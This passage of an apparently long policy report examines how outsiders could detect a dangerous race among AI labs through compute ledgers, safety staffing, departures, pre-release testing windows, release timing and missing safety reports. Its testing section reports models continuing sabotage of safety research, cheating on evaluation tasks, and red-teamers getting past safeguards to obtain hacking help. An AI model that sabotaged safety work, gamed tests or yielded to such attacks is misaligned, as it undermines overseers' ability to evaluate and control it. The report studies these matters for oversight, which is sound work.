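| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 | −15.1 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 | +12.8 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 | −2.3 |

The total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had mostly moved their chips to other models, so someone who heard that OpenAI had cut work on its most advanced model by more than half might have wrongly concluded that the lab had slowed down a great deal. OpenAI similarly says compute will "naturally be channeled into alternative uses" when a lab introduces new controls.

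The figures cover only the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, not pretraining. Chip-hours are also an imperfect measure of progress. An hour spent on an older model may well contribute less to the next model than an hour spent on Astra, in which case the restrictions slowed OpenAI by more than 2%. But a reported pause on one model does not necessarily mean the whole lab has slowed down, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the numbers that show this.

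A ledger like Dean and Larsen's would probably have caught the August shift, because training on Astra and training on other models both count as capabilities research. The weeks before might have been harder to classify. OpenAI reports that most of the Astra compute between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safety and security improvements, but these were also reinforcement learning runs. Auditors would need to know the purpose of each run to classify it correctly.

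### What spending figures add

Outsiders also need an independent estimate of a lab's total compute, both to interpret the shares and to notice chips that the lab left out. Epoch AI has been building such estimates since September 2026. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives figures for the compute that five developers use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the five as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Epoch estimates the compute that developers use separately from the compute they own because some developers mostly rent their chips from other companies.

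Securities filings can help check such estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest labs plan to build infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits can cover. They therefore need outside money, and companies that raise it from the public have to file accounts. Suppose a filing shows that a lab spent $10 billion on rented compute in a quarter, at an average of $2.50 per chip-hour. That pays for 4 billion chip-hours. If the lab's ledger accounts for only 3.2 billion, auditors should ask how the lab used the other 20%.

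Spending is an imprecise guide to a lab's compute because labs sign long contracts at confidential prices, pay for some capacity in advance and sometimes own the chips. Google and Meta report spending for the whole company, which includes a great deal besides their AI labs. Filings also arrive weeks after the end of a quarter. Total spending doesn't show how a lab divided its compute between safety and capabilities, so a lab could cut all its safety research without changing the total.

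Audited financial accounts are most useful for detecting hidden outside compute, the loophole that a ledger is worst at closing. A lab that rented secret capacity would also have to disguise the cost in its accounts, unless a partner secretly paid for it, and the penalties for deceiving investors are usually much heavier than those for mislabelling an experiment.

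## Safety staff and safety budgets

A record of a lab's chips leaves out the people who decide what to test and whether the results are good enough. A lab could report how many people work on safety, what share of its research staff they make up, how many safety jobs are vacant, and who has left and why. It could also report how much compute it promised its safety teams, how much they received, and whether those teams can delay a release. If a lab decided to cut safety work, some of these figures would change within weeks and others only months later.

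### Why a headcount misleads

Suppose a lab with 2,000 researchers, 100 of them safety staff, grows to 4,000 researchers and hires 50 more people for safety. The lab can truthfully announce that it has increased its safety staff by half, although their share of the research staff has fallen by a quarter. It then relabels 100 product engineers, already among the 4,000, as safety staff because they work on content filters.

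| | Safety staff | All research staff | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| After growth | 150 | 4,000 | 3.75% |
| After relabelling | 250 | 4,000 | 6.25% |

The share is now higher than at the start, although nobody has changed jobs since the lab grew. Outsiders could detect this trick if the lab reported hires, transfers and reclassifications separately. The last row would then show 100 reclassifications and no hires.

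Reorganisations cause a similar problem, whether or not the company intends to mislead. OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026 as the company merged safety and research, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). One executive now oversees both, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). The merger might help safety if it brings safety researchers closer to decisions about training. But it also makes it harder to say who counts as safety staff, so figures from before and after the merger may not be comparable.

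Outsiders have also struggled to establish whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Vacancies are probably more useful than headcounts for detecting a race. If a lab with 130 safety staff has approved 20 more posts and cancels 15 of them in the week after a rival's launch, its list of approved posts shrinks that week but its headcount stays the same. Labs advertise many of their jobs, so outsiders could check part of the list by saving the advertisements. A lab could keep advertising posts it doesn't intend to fill, but it would then have to explain why they stayed empty.

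### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work.

The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounds. If the compute secured by mid-2023 came to 100 units, for example, the team's share would be 20 units, or 5 a year when spread evenly over four years. If the company was using 1,000 units a year by the fourth year, it could give the team 0.5% of that and still keep its promise.

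Even so, OpenAI reportedly fell short. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's compute never came close to 20%. Leike resigned that month, in the same week that Sutskever left. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). OpenAI then dissolved the team, less than a year after announcing it, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

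Leike's remark points to commercial pressure, but these accounts don't tie any particular refusal to a rival's move. Dated records of what the team requested and received could have shown such a link. They would also have revealed the refusals within weeks, whereas the public learned of them about ten months after the promise.

It also matters when safety research receives its compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Taking extra compute for safety from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while taking it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. In the baseline case, a plan that takes compute from customers and gives safety research more of it early on cuts the probability of catastrophe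 from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can check, so they should not be read as forecasts. Still, the model suggests that a lab that waited until the final year to deliver all its promised compute would lose much of the benefit. It also weakens the excuse that a lab can't promise a fixed share until it knows how well safety research works. Among the fixed-share rules Gan tested, committing before knowing this had little downside, unless the safety work also advanced capabilities.

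### What outsiders can estimate now

Public estimates of safety headcount are either old or cover the whole field instead of one lab. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that departures had reduced them to about 16. He was recalling these numbers and used his own idea of who counted. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese put the field at roughly 600 technical safety staff and 500 others by listing organisations and estimating the staff of each. Outsiders can use that method to tell whether the field is growing, but not how a particular lab responded to a competitor.

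The best recent figure for a lab's safety effort is a share of compute rather than a staff count. Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety during one week in July. It cautions that it expects its measurements would shift if labs coordinated on slowing down.

OpenAI said in August that new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. If this means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes about 17% of the combined total. This doesn't show that OpenAI spends nearly three times as much on safety as Anthropic, because monitoring checks what AI systems are doing now, whereas safety research looks for better ways to control them. Monitoring also grows with the work it covers, so a lab that doubled its training would double its monitoring.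 If it reported monitoring and safety research together, its safety budget would rise because it was racing harder.

### The departures of autumn 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked on pretraining, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and left the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. Leaving at that point cost him money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. (He still held shares in OpenAI.)

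Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Stanciuc (2026) noted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called safety work inadequate to the pressure on it but did not call it fake. His resignation is therefore good evidence of pressure but little evidence of whether Anthropic had already cut its safety effort. A tally of departing safety staff would have missed him, since his job was to make models more capable.

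Anthropic's official reply cited "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to several outlets, paddo reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that he also said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for controlling superintelligent AI, and that the risk from current models was low. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

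Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR about two weeks before Coxon's resignation became news. He had planned to explain his departure "at some point", and did so on 11 September only because of Coxon. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. This is close to the definition of a dangerous race, and it comes from someone who worked on safety at one of these companies. But he gives no example of a project that Anthropic cut, or the date of any cut.

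David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years and published an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He objected in particular to the company's reliance on trial and error, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

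Robinson's account is more useful than Coxon's for detecting a race because he saw how safety work fitted into actual launches. But he blames the company's culture, and a company with no rivals might also prefer trial and error, so his account doesn't show how much of the haste comes from competition.

By then OpenAI had also dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They say the company punished them for speaking openly about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). The company called it a "breach of trust" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers write that the dismissals have made former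 colleagues afraid to speak.

A table of departures with a single "reason" column would hide this dispute. It would be better for the employee and the company to each file a reason with a regulator, along with the employee's role and length of service. Employees would report honestly only if the law protected whistleblowers well.

Even when departing staff give honest reasons for leaving, outsiders need to know how many people normally leave. A lab with 150 safety staff and an ordinary departure rate of 15% a year loses about 1.9 of them in an average month. If they decide independently, three or more will leave in 29% of months, and six or more in only about 1%. Three resignations in a month would therefore be almost no evidence of a problem, even though they would make headlines, but six would need an explanation. The calculation doesn't hold when people influence each other, as Coxon influenced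 Benton's decision to speak.

### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded employees to quit the frontier labs. He argues in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that the labs' safety efforts do too little to slow the race and sometimes conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He grants that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. He is recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he founded to build safer AI, so he has a stake in whether they leave.

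Whether he is right depends largely on what safety staff can change from inside. A lab is more dangerous without them if they can stop a dangerous release, but they may achieve more elsewhere if they can only document other people's decisions. Outsiders also lose inside help when safety staff leave. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI for its investigation of the July break-ins, and an outside evaluator will learn less if nobody inside a lab wants to help.

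The call also makes departures harder to interpret. Suppose a wave of safety resignations would once have raised an outsider's belief in a dangerous race from 30% to 56%, as the sign in the earlier example did. If many people now leave on principle, such a wave might occur in 70% of race periods and 50% of others, and would raise the belief only to 37.5%. (These percentages are also invented.) Later on, a lack of objections would be less reassuring too, because the people most likely to object would already have left.

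A resignation that names a cancelled test or a refused request is still strong evidence, whatever Bengio has said, because outsiders can ask the lab about that event. Whether the lab refills the posts within a few months or quietly closes them is also informative.

### Whether safety staff can delay a release

Labs sometimes hold models back. OpenAI delayed a release over safety concerns, according to KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Neither report shows whether safety staff could have stopped a release the chief executive wanted. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Safety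 Advisory Group made recommendations, but the company's leaders made the decisions.

A lab could publish a record of every time safety staff asked for a delay, how long they asked for, who decided and what happened. If leaders had granted six of eight requests in one year and then refused four in a row after a rival's launch, that would be some of the most direct evidence of a race that staffing data could provide. A record with no refusals is harder to interpret. Leaders may have granted every request, or staff may have stopped asking because they expected to be refused. An anonymous staff survey, run by someone outside the lab, could help distinguish these cases.

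### How early the warning comes, and what automation does to it

Refused requests for compute or for more time, and cancelled vacancies, can give early warning because they record decisions as managers make them. Headcount changes more slowly, since hiring takes months and few labs would dismiss a whole safety team at once. Departures usually come later still. Leike left after months of struggling to get chips, and Robinson after a dozen launches. Coxon spoke before he had seen Anthropic cut any corners, but such an early warning is a prediction about the lab's behaviour, which outsiders still need other evidence to test.

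Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI systems do more of the research. In a lab with 100 safety staff among 2,000 researchers, safety staff make up 5% of headcount. If AI agents double each safety researcher's output but multiply everyone else's by five, safety work falls to about 2% of the lab's output (200 units out of 9,700), while the headcount share stays at 5%. Headcount can also understate safety work. A safety team might shrink from 100 people to 60 and still do more work than before, because agents now run its experiments.

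Labs would therefore need to report the compute that safety researchers' agents use as well as the number of researchers. Headcount still matters because people have to judge whether the agents' safety research is sound. If the agents produce ten times as many results and the number of people qualified to check them stays the same, each result can be checked only a tenth as thoroughly unless checking also gets faster. The number of experienced reviewers, and the hours they spend on each major result, may soon be more informative than the size of the safety team.

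## How long models are tested before release

Safety staff need time with a model before the lab releases it. Testing is tempting to cut when a rival has just launched, because an extra week of tests can delay a release by a week. A lab and an outside evaluator can honestly report quite different testing times for the same model, depending on when they start and stop counting, so testing time is harder to report consistently than it looks.

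### The dates that make testing time measurable

Labs save versions of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, throughout training, and outside evaluators often receive an early one. A useful record would therefore identify which version each group tested and when.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Main training ends | 1 March |
| Staff begin using the model in their own work | 3 March |
| Outside evaluators get version A | 10 March |
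| Outside evaluators get version B, which the lab later releases | 17 March |
| Managers decide to release | 20 March |
| Last safety test ends | 24 March |
| Release | 27 March |

*Testing time* runs from the end of main training until the tests end or managers decide to release, whichever comes first, because a test that finishes after the decision can't influence it. In the example, it is 19 days. *Outside-access time* is how long a third-party evaluator can use the model before the decision, which is 10 days in the example. The *version gap* is everything that changed between the tested version and the released one, such as further training or new safeguards. Evaluators in the example had only 3 days with the version the public would get, but the lab could still truthfully announce more than three weeks of testing.

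A model can have two release dates, one for selected partners and one for general release. R&D World reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on 26 June 2026. A lab could count weeks of partner use as testing before the general release, although other companies would already be relying on the model.

GPT-5 has one of the better public records of pre-release testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the access periods that labs and evaluators have published. miclchen compiled it using an AI model and spot-checked the results. METR received a first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR had access four weeks before release but worked on the evaluation for three, which left OpenAI six days to act on the results.

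The reported length of testing also depends on whether a lab counts calendar days or working days. For OpenAI's o3, the system card gives 15 days and METR gives three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI counted working days.

### OpenAI's move from months to days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). Testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and one called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. When a journalist asked about the story the following week, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to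 the company's updated safety framework. Outsiders can use such a framework to learn which tests a lab plans to run, but not how many days testers had.

The anonymous account is well sourced, with eight people behind it, and published dates partly support it. According to miclchen, METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with an early version of GPT-4.5 before its release in February 2025. For GPT-4, OpenAI had started recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch, but they gave general feedback while OpenAI was still developing the model, which differs from METR's work. The comparison also relies heavily on GPT-4, whose release was unusually slow.

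The reports connect the cuts to competition with Google, Meta and xAI only in general terms. Outsiders would need OpenAI's planned testing dates as well as the actual ones to establish that connection. Aggregator websites repeat claims that testing time has fallen by 40 to 60%, or by 70 to 80%, but without a primary source these figures are not evidence.

### What evaluators got in 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers said they were getting far less time before releases, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on usage. If a set of tests takes 10 days at full speed and three groups share the connection equally, each group needs 30 days. If a lab then reports 10 days of access, each group could have run only about a third of the tests that the figure suggests.

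Labs grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side". This may be why some complaints are anonymous, and it could mean that public complaints understate the problem.

Some stated testing periods for 2026 models are available from miclchen, the evaluators and two Anthropic documents, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for their 5.1 successors. In each pair, Fable is for general use and Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, got no access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

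| Model and month | Outside evaluator | Access before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | UK AISI | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | US government's CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April | SecureBio (biosecurity) | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Fable 5, June | UK AISI (safeguards only) | Two to three days of results, with tests unfinished at release | Anthropic |
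| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | METR | 10 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | UK AISI | None | IT Pro |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks. The longest period in the table is half that. But the table covers only disclosed testing periods, so it may not represent the industry. METR (2026), for example, describes in detail what OpenAI let it use to test GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how long it had access.

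Following one evaluator over time is more informative than comparing different evaluators. METR had about a week with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5, and two weeks each with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Mythos 5.1, so its testing time has not steadily declined. AISI's access to Anthropic's models appears to have declined steadily. It had 8 days with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 3 working days with Opus 4.6, what it called a "compressed testing window" for Fable 5's safeguards, and no access to Mythos 5.1.

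The last of these may have little to do with haste. Anthropic let American organisations similar to AISI test Mythos 5.1, and the US had temporarily restricted exports of its predecessor in June. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that in late September AISI looked set to miss further new models, this time from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. National policy could produce this pattern without any race between labs. Whatever the cause, the delay still matters, because AISI was to receive Mythos 5.1 too late for Anthropic to change the safeguards before launch, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

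An evaluator's refusal to reach a conclusion can be more informative than the number of days it had for testing. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR assessed Mythos 5 but said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to be confident.

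Counting published evaluations would be less helpful, because the count can fall for reasons other than reduced testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model reports from 2025 that METR produced with labs, and two from 2026. But in 2026 METR also wrote assessments for Anthropic's system cards and spent part of the year examining whole companies instead of single models.

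### Testing one version and releasing another

Except where noted, Anthropic's own tests in the June system card used the final version of the model. METR and AISI tested the capabilities of earlier versions, which makes some of their findings hard to interpret. In one experiment, AISI started models partway through a task whose earlier steps had sabotaged safety research. The early version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for two Opus models. But AISI tested the release versions of those older models, and later training might have fixed the problem in Mythos 5 or made it worse, so the comparison doesn't show how the finished Mythos 5 would have behaved.

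Changes to safeguards can also use up an evaluator's time. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic engaged to attack its safeguards, found a way around an early version, then needed five days of work to adapt the attack to the launch version. An evaluator who gets the final version five days before release could spend all of that time adapting an old attack.

Labs could prove which version they tested by giving an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so the auditor could later check whether the released model matches the tested one without seeing the weights beforehand. But the auditor could not tell from the hash how large a change was, because a trivial adjustment alters it as completely as a month of training. The lab would also have to report how much further training it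 did and which safeguards it changed.

### When a shorter period is innocent

A lab may need less testing time because it has automated its tests, even if it hasn't skipped any. For example, 400 two-hour tests take about 33 days if run one at a time, but less than two days if run 20 at a time.

Fast tests can stop being informative, though. Mythos 5 exceeded Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on all but one of a set of automated research tasks, so Anthropic no longer treats the set as evidence that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. METR had a different problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which often cheated. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated that the model had even odds of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR considered neither figure robust. Evaluators needed better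 tests, because extra days with the same tests would not have solved this.

Better tests can take more time and money than a short access period allows. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require his team to buy information about unknown software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

A small update may also need less testing than a new frontier model. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and 4.8, it already had a more capable model that had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, so it could infer that the weaker ones hadn't either. This inference is reasonable for capabilities but not for behaviour, since a less capable model can be less honest or more reckless.

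Testing can also start during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, reported that OpenAI said in September it would allow this, but named no partner and set no terms of access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access. If evaluators follow a model for two months of training, a short testing period at the end may be adequate. The definition of testing time above excludes those two months, so labs should report them separately.

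Some tests cannot be shortened. A test of whether an AI agent misbehaves on the fifth day of a task takes at least five days. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before it made an early version of Mythos Preview widely available to its staff on 24 February 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, when the company monitored the model in use. Anthropic also considered its evidence on Mythos 5.1's behaviour somewhat weaker than its August evidence on Mythos 5, because staff had used the newer model less.

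### What labs should report beside the number of days

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a minimum testing period. A lab could use a new version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after it filed the version's hash with an auditor. The minimum would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Because the period would begin at filing, the lab couldn't backdate it. The lab could keep training in the meantime, because blocking further training would encourage it to save fewer versions for testers to examine.

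A minimum testing period would protect some testing time, but it would also make testing time a worse indicator. If every lab waited exactly 10 days, outsiders could no longer use the number to tell a careful lab from a hurried one, and they would need to know how each lab used those days.

A list of planned tests, filed before testing begins, would help outsiders most in detecting a race. Suppose two labs each plan 50 tests and report 10 days of testing. One completes 48, while the other completes 20 and drops the rest in the week after a rival's launch. Only the second looks like a lab in a dangerous race. Labs should give a reason for each dropped test, since they may have replaced some with better ones. A lab could still game the list by planning fewer tests or adding trivial ones, so outsiders should compare each plan with the one for the previous model.

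Staff hours show how much human effort went into the tests. Anthropic's June card already gives them for some outside testing. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get past the safeguards on a ransomware task. These testers mostly attacked an older Claude model with very similar safeguards, so labs should report which model version was tested along with the hours.

Finally, labs should list the findings that were still unresolved when they decided to release a model. Within a few hours, AISI found a way to get Fable 5 to answer harmful hacking questions. With about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. It had not reliably obtained complete attacks by the release, but was working on changes it thought might succeed. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these findings. A dated list of them, with the name of whoever accepted each risk,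 would show whether a lab released models with more unresolved problems when a competitor was close behind.

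## Release timing, missing reports and loosened safety rules

Outsiders depend on the labs to learn how long testers had with a model, but they can see for themselves when a lab released the model, whether a safety report came with it and how the lab has changed its published safety rules. Release dates are weak evidence of a dangerous race, and late reports are somewhat stronger evidence. Some rule changes are much stronger evidence, because several labs now state in writing that their safeguards depend on what rivals do.

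### Shorter gaps between releases

Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, dated 67 flagship releases from seven labs. Across the industry, the average gap between one release and the next fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. Much of that fall reflects new entrants. If eight labs each release a model every 56 days, the industry produces one a week even though no lab has sped up. Individual labs have also become faster, though:

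| Average days between releases | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 116 | 55 | 29 |
| OpenAI | 103 | 52 | 35 |

Segreto's data omit at least one release. He writes that Meta had released no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark in April 2026. Epoch AI's dates do reproduce his last two averages for the time between Anthropic's releases. Those averages leave out intervals that run across the new year, such as the 73 days between Anthropic's last release of 2025 and its first of 2026. With those intervals included, Anthropic's average fell from 66 days to 36, still a drop of nearly half.

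Shorter gaps between releases don't show that labs are giving up safety work. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index rose at a steady 14 points a year from September 2024, while the gaps halved. The labs were largely spreading similar progress over more releases. Claude Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above Opus 4.6, less than the uncertainty in either score, whereas Claude Fable 5 scored nearly five points above Opus 4.8. Segreto calls release frequency on its own "marketing noise", and he is about right if the aim is to detect a race.

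### A test for bunching

A more specific suspicion is that labs time their releases to match or pre-empt a rival's. Suppose lab A releases a model every 60 days. The release day, the three days before it and the three days after it make a 7-day window, so a randomly timed release by lab B has a chance of *p* = 7/60, or about 12%, of falling inside one. If B makes eight releases, the chance that at least four of them do so is

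the sum, for *k* from 4 to 8, of C(8, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* releases out of eight. The sum is about 0.9%, so chance alone would produce such a pattern about once in 110 times.

Real labs don't release at regular intervals, but the test still works if we count the days that the windows cover. Epoch AI lists OpenAI models released on 16 dates between 1 January 2025 and 31 July 2026. Windows extending three days either side of those dates cover 102 of the 577 days, or 18%. Anthropic released models on 13 dates in the same period, so about 2.3 of them should fall inside the windows by chance.

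Three Claude releases came within three days of an OpenAI release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Opus 4.1 came out that August, on the same day as OpenAI's gpt-oss models and two days before GPT-5. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026. Three or more such matches would occur by chance about 41% of the time, so these dates are no real evidence of bunching.

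The two same-day releases aren't very surprising either, though they look more suspicious. Both labs released only on weekdays, and with 413 weekdays in the period, two or more exact matches would happen by chance about 9% of the time. Even 9% understates how easily chance could produce a result this striking, because an observer who picks the same-day test after seeing the list has picked the test that gives the most striking result. Trying many pairs of labs causes a similar problem. Five labs make ten pairs, and if the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one would show a one-in-110 pattern by luck is about 8%.

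The test could also miss real bunching. Anthropic would have needed six matches out of 13 to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, so a lab could time two or three launches against a rival and the dates alone wouldn't prove it. The result also depends on which release date is used. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July 2026, but OpenAI's partners had it from 26 June, four days before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5. If the gap had been three days, the earlier date would have counted as a match.

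### Why bunching may be only marketing

Even a clear pattern in release dates would not show whether labs had rushed safety testing, because a launch date is one of the last things a lab decides. A lab may finish all its tests, hold the model for two weeks and then launch it on the morning of a rival's announcement to share the press coverage. The two releases would fall on the same day even though the second lab had more time for testing than it needed.

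Labs also share a calendar. The newsletter AI Central reported that DeepSeek was aiming to release its V4 model around the Lunar New Year on 17 February 2026, as it had done with an earlier model launched during a major holiday. Three other Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and Alibaba, released models in the week before the holiday. They may have been watching each other, or they may all have wanted the same audience. (DeepSeek missed the date, and Epoch AI lists V4 only in late April.)

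As with training runs, release dates filed with a regulator in advance would help tell these cases apart, because they would show whether a lab moved a release forward after a rival's launch. A lab could defeat this check by always filing dates that are too early, so that every release looks delayed. Regulators would therefore have to compare each delay with the lab's usual delay.

### Late and missing reports

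A lab in a hurry can delay writing up its tests more easily than it can skip them, since customers can use a model without its documentation. A late report may therefore be one of the first visible signs of haste, though it may also mean only that the writing fell behind.

In 2025, Google was "significantly delayed" in publishing a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). British lawmakers questioned the company about its public commitments to release such documents. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Both models came out when several labs were releasing models. Epoch AI lists releases by Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI between 31 March and 17 April that year.

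The releases came close together, so haste is a plausible explanation, but it fits Google better than Meta. Google published its report once the rush was over, as a lab that was only short of time would be expected to. Meta never published one, probably because it preferred to keep the information private. There is no evidence in either case that a rival's launch caused the lapse, and a late or missing report does not show that the lab skipped a test.

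To measure how late a report is, outsiders need to know when the first outside user got the model, when it was generally released and when the report was published. They also need to know which releases require a report at all. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) requires the company to assess a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before its first external deployment. Later versions need another assessment only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for their safety. Small releases to trusted testers may not need one. These exceptions are sensible when labs release updates every month, but they also let a lab avoid an assessment, and the report on it, by calling a new model a new version of an existing one.

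Labs can also publish a report on time but leave things out. Anthropic now issues a Risk Report on all its models and safeguards every three to six months. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) allows each report to describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says last-minute updates make a thorough report harder to write. But it was releasing a model about every 29 days, so a report could be one model behind when it comes out.

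The same revision requires Anthropic to share the complete, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic says some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely as the company grows. The revision also requires Anthropic to state publicly, in general terms, when it has redacted something, so outsiders will learn more often that a passage is missing.

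### What the Foundation Model Transparency Index can show

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for how much they disclose about their data, computing power, risks, users and effects on society. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023.

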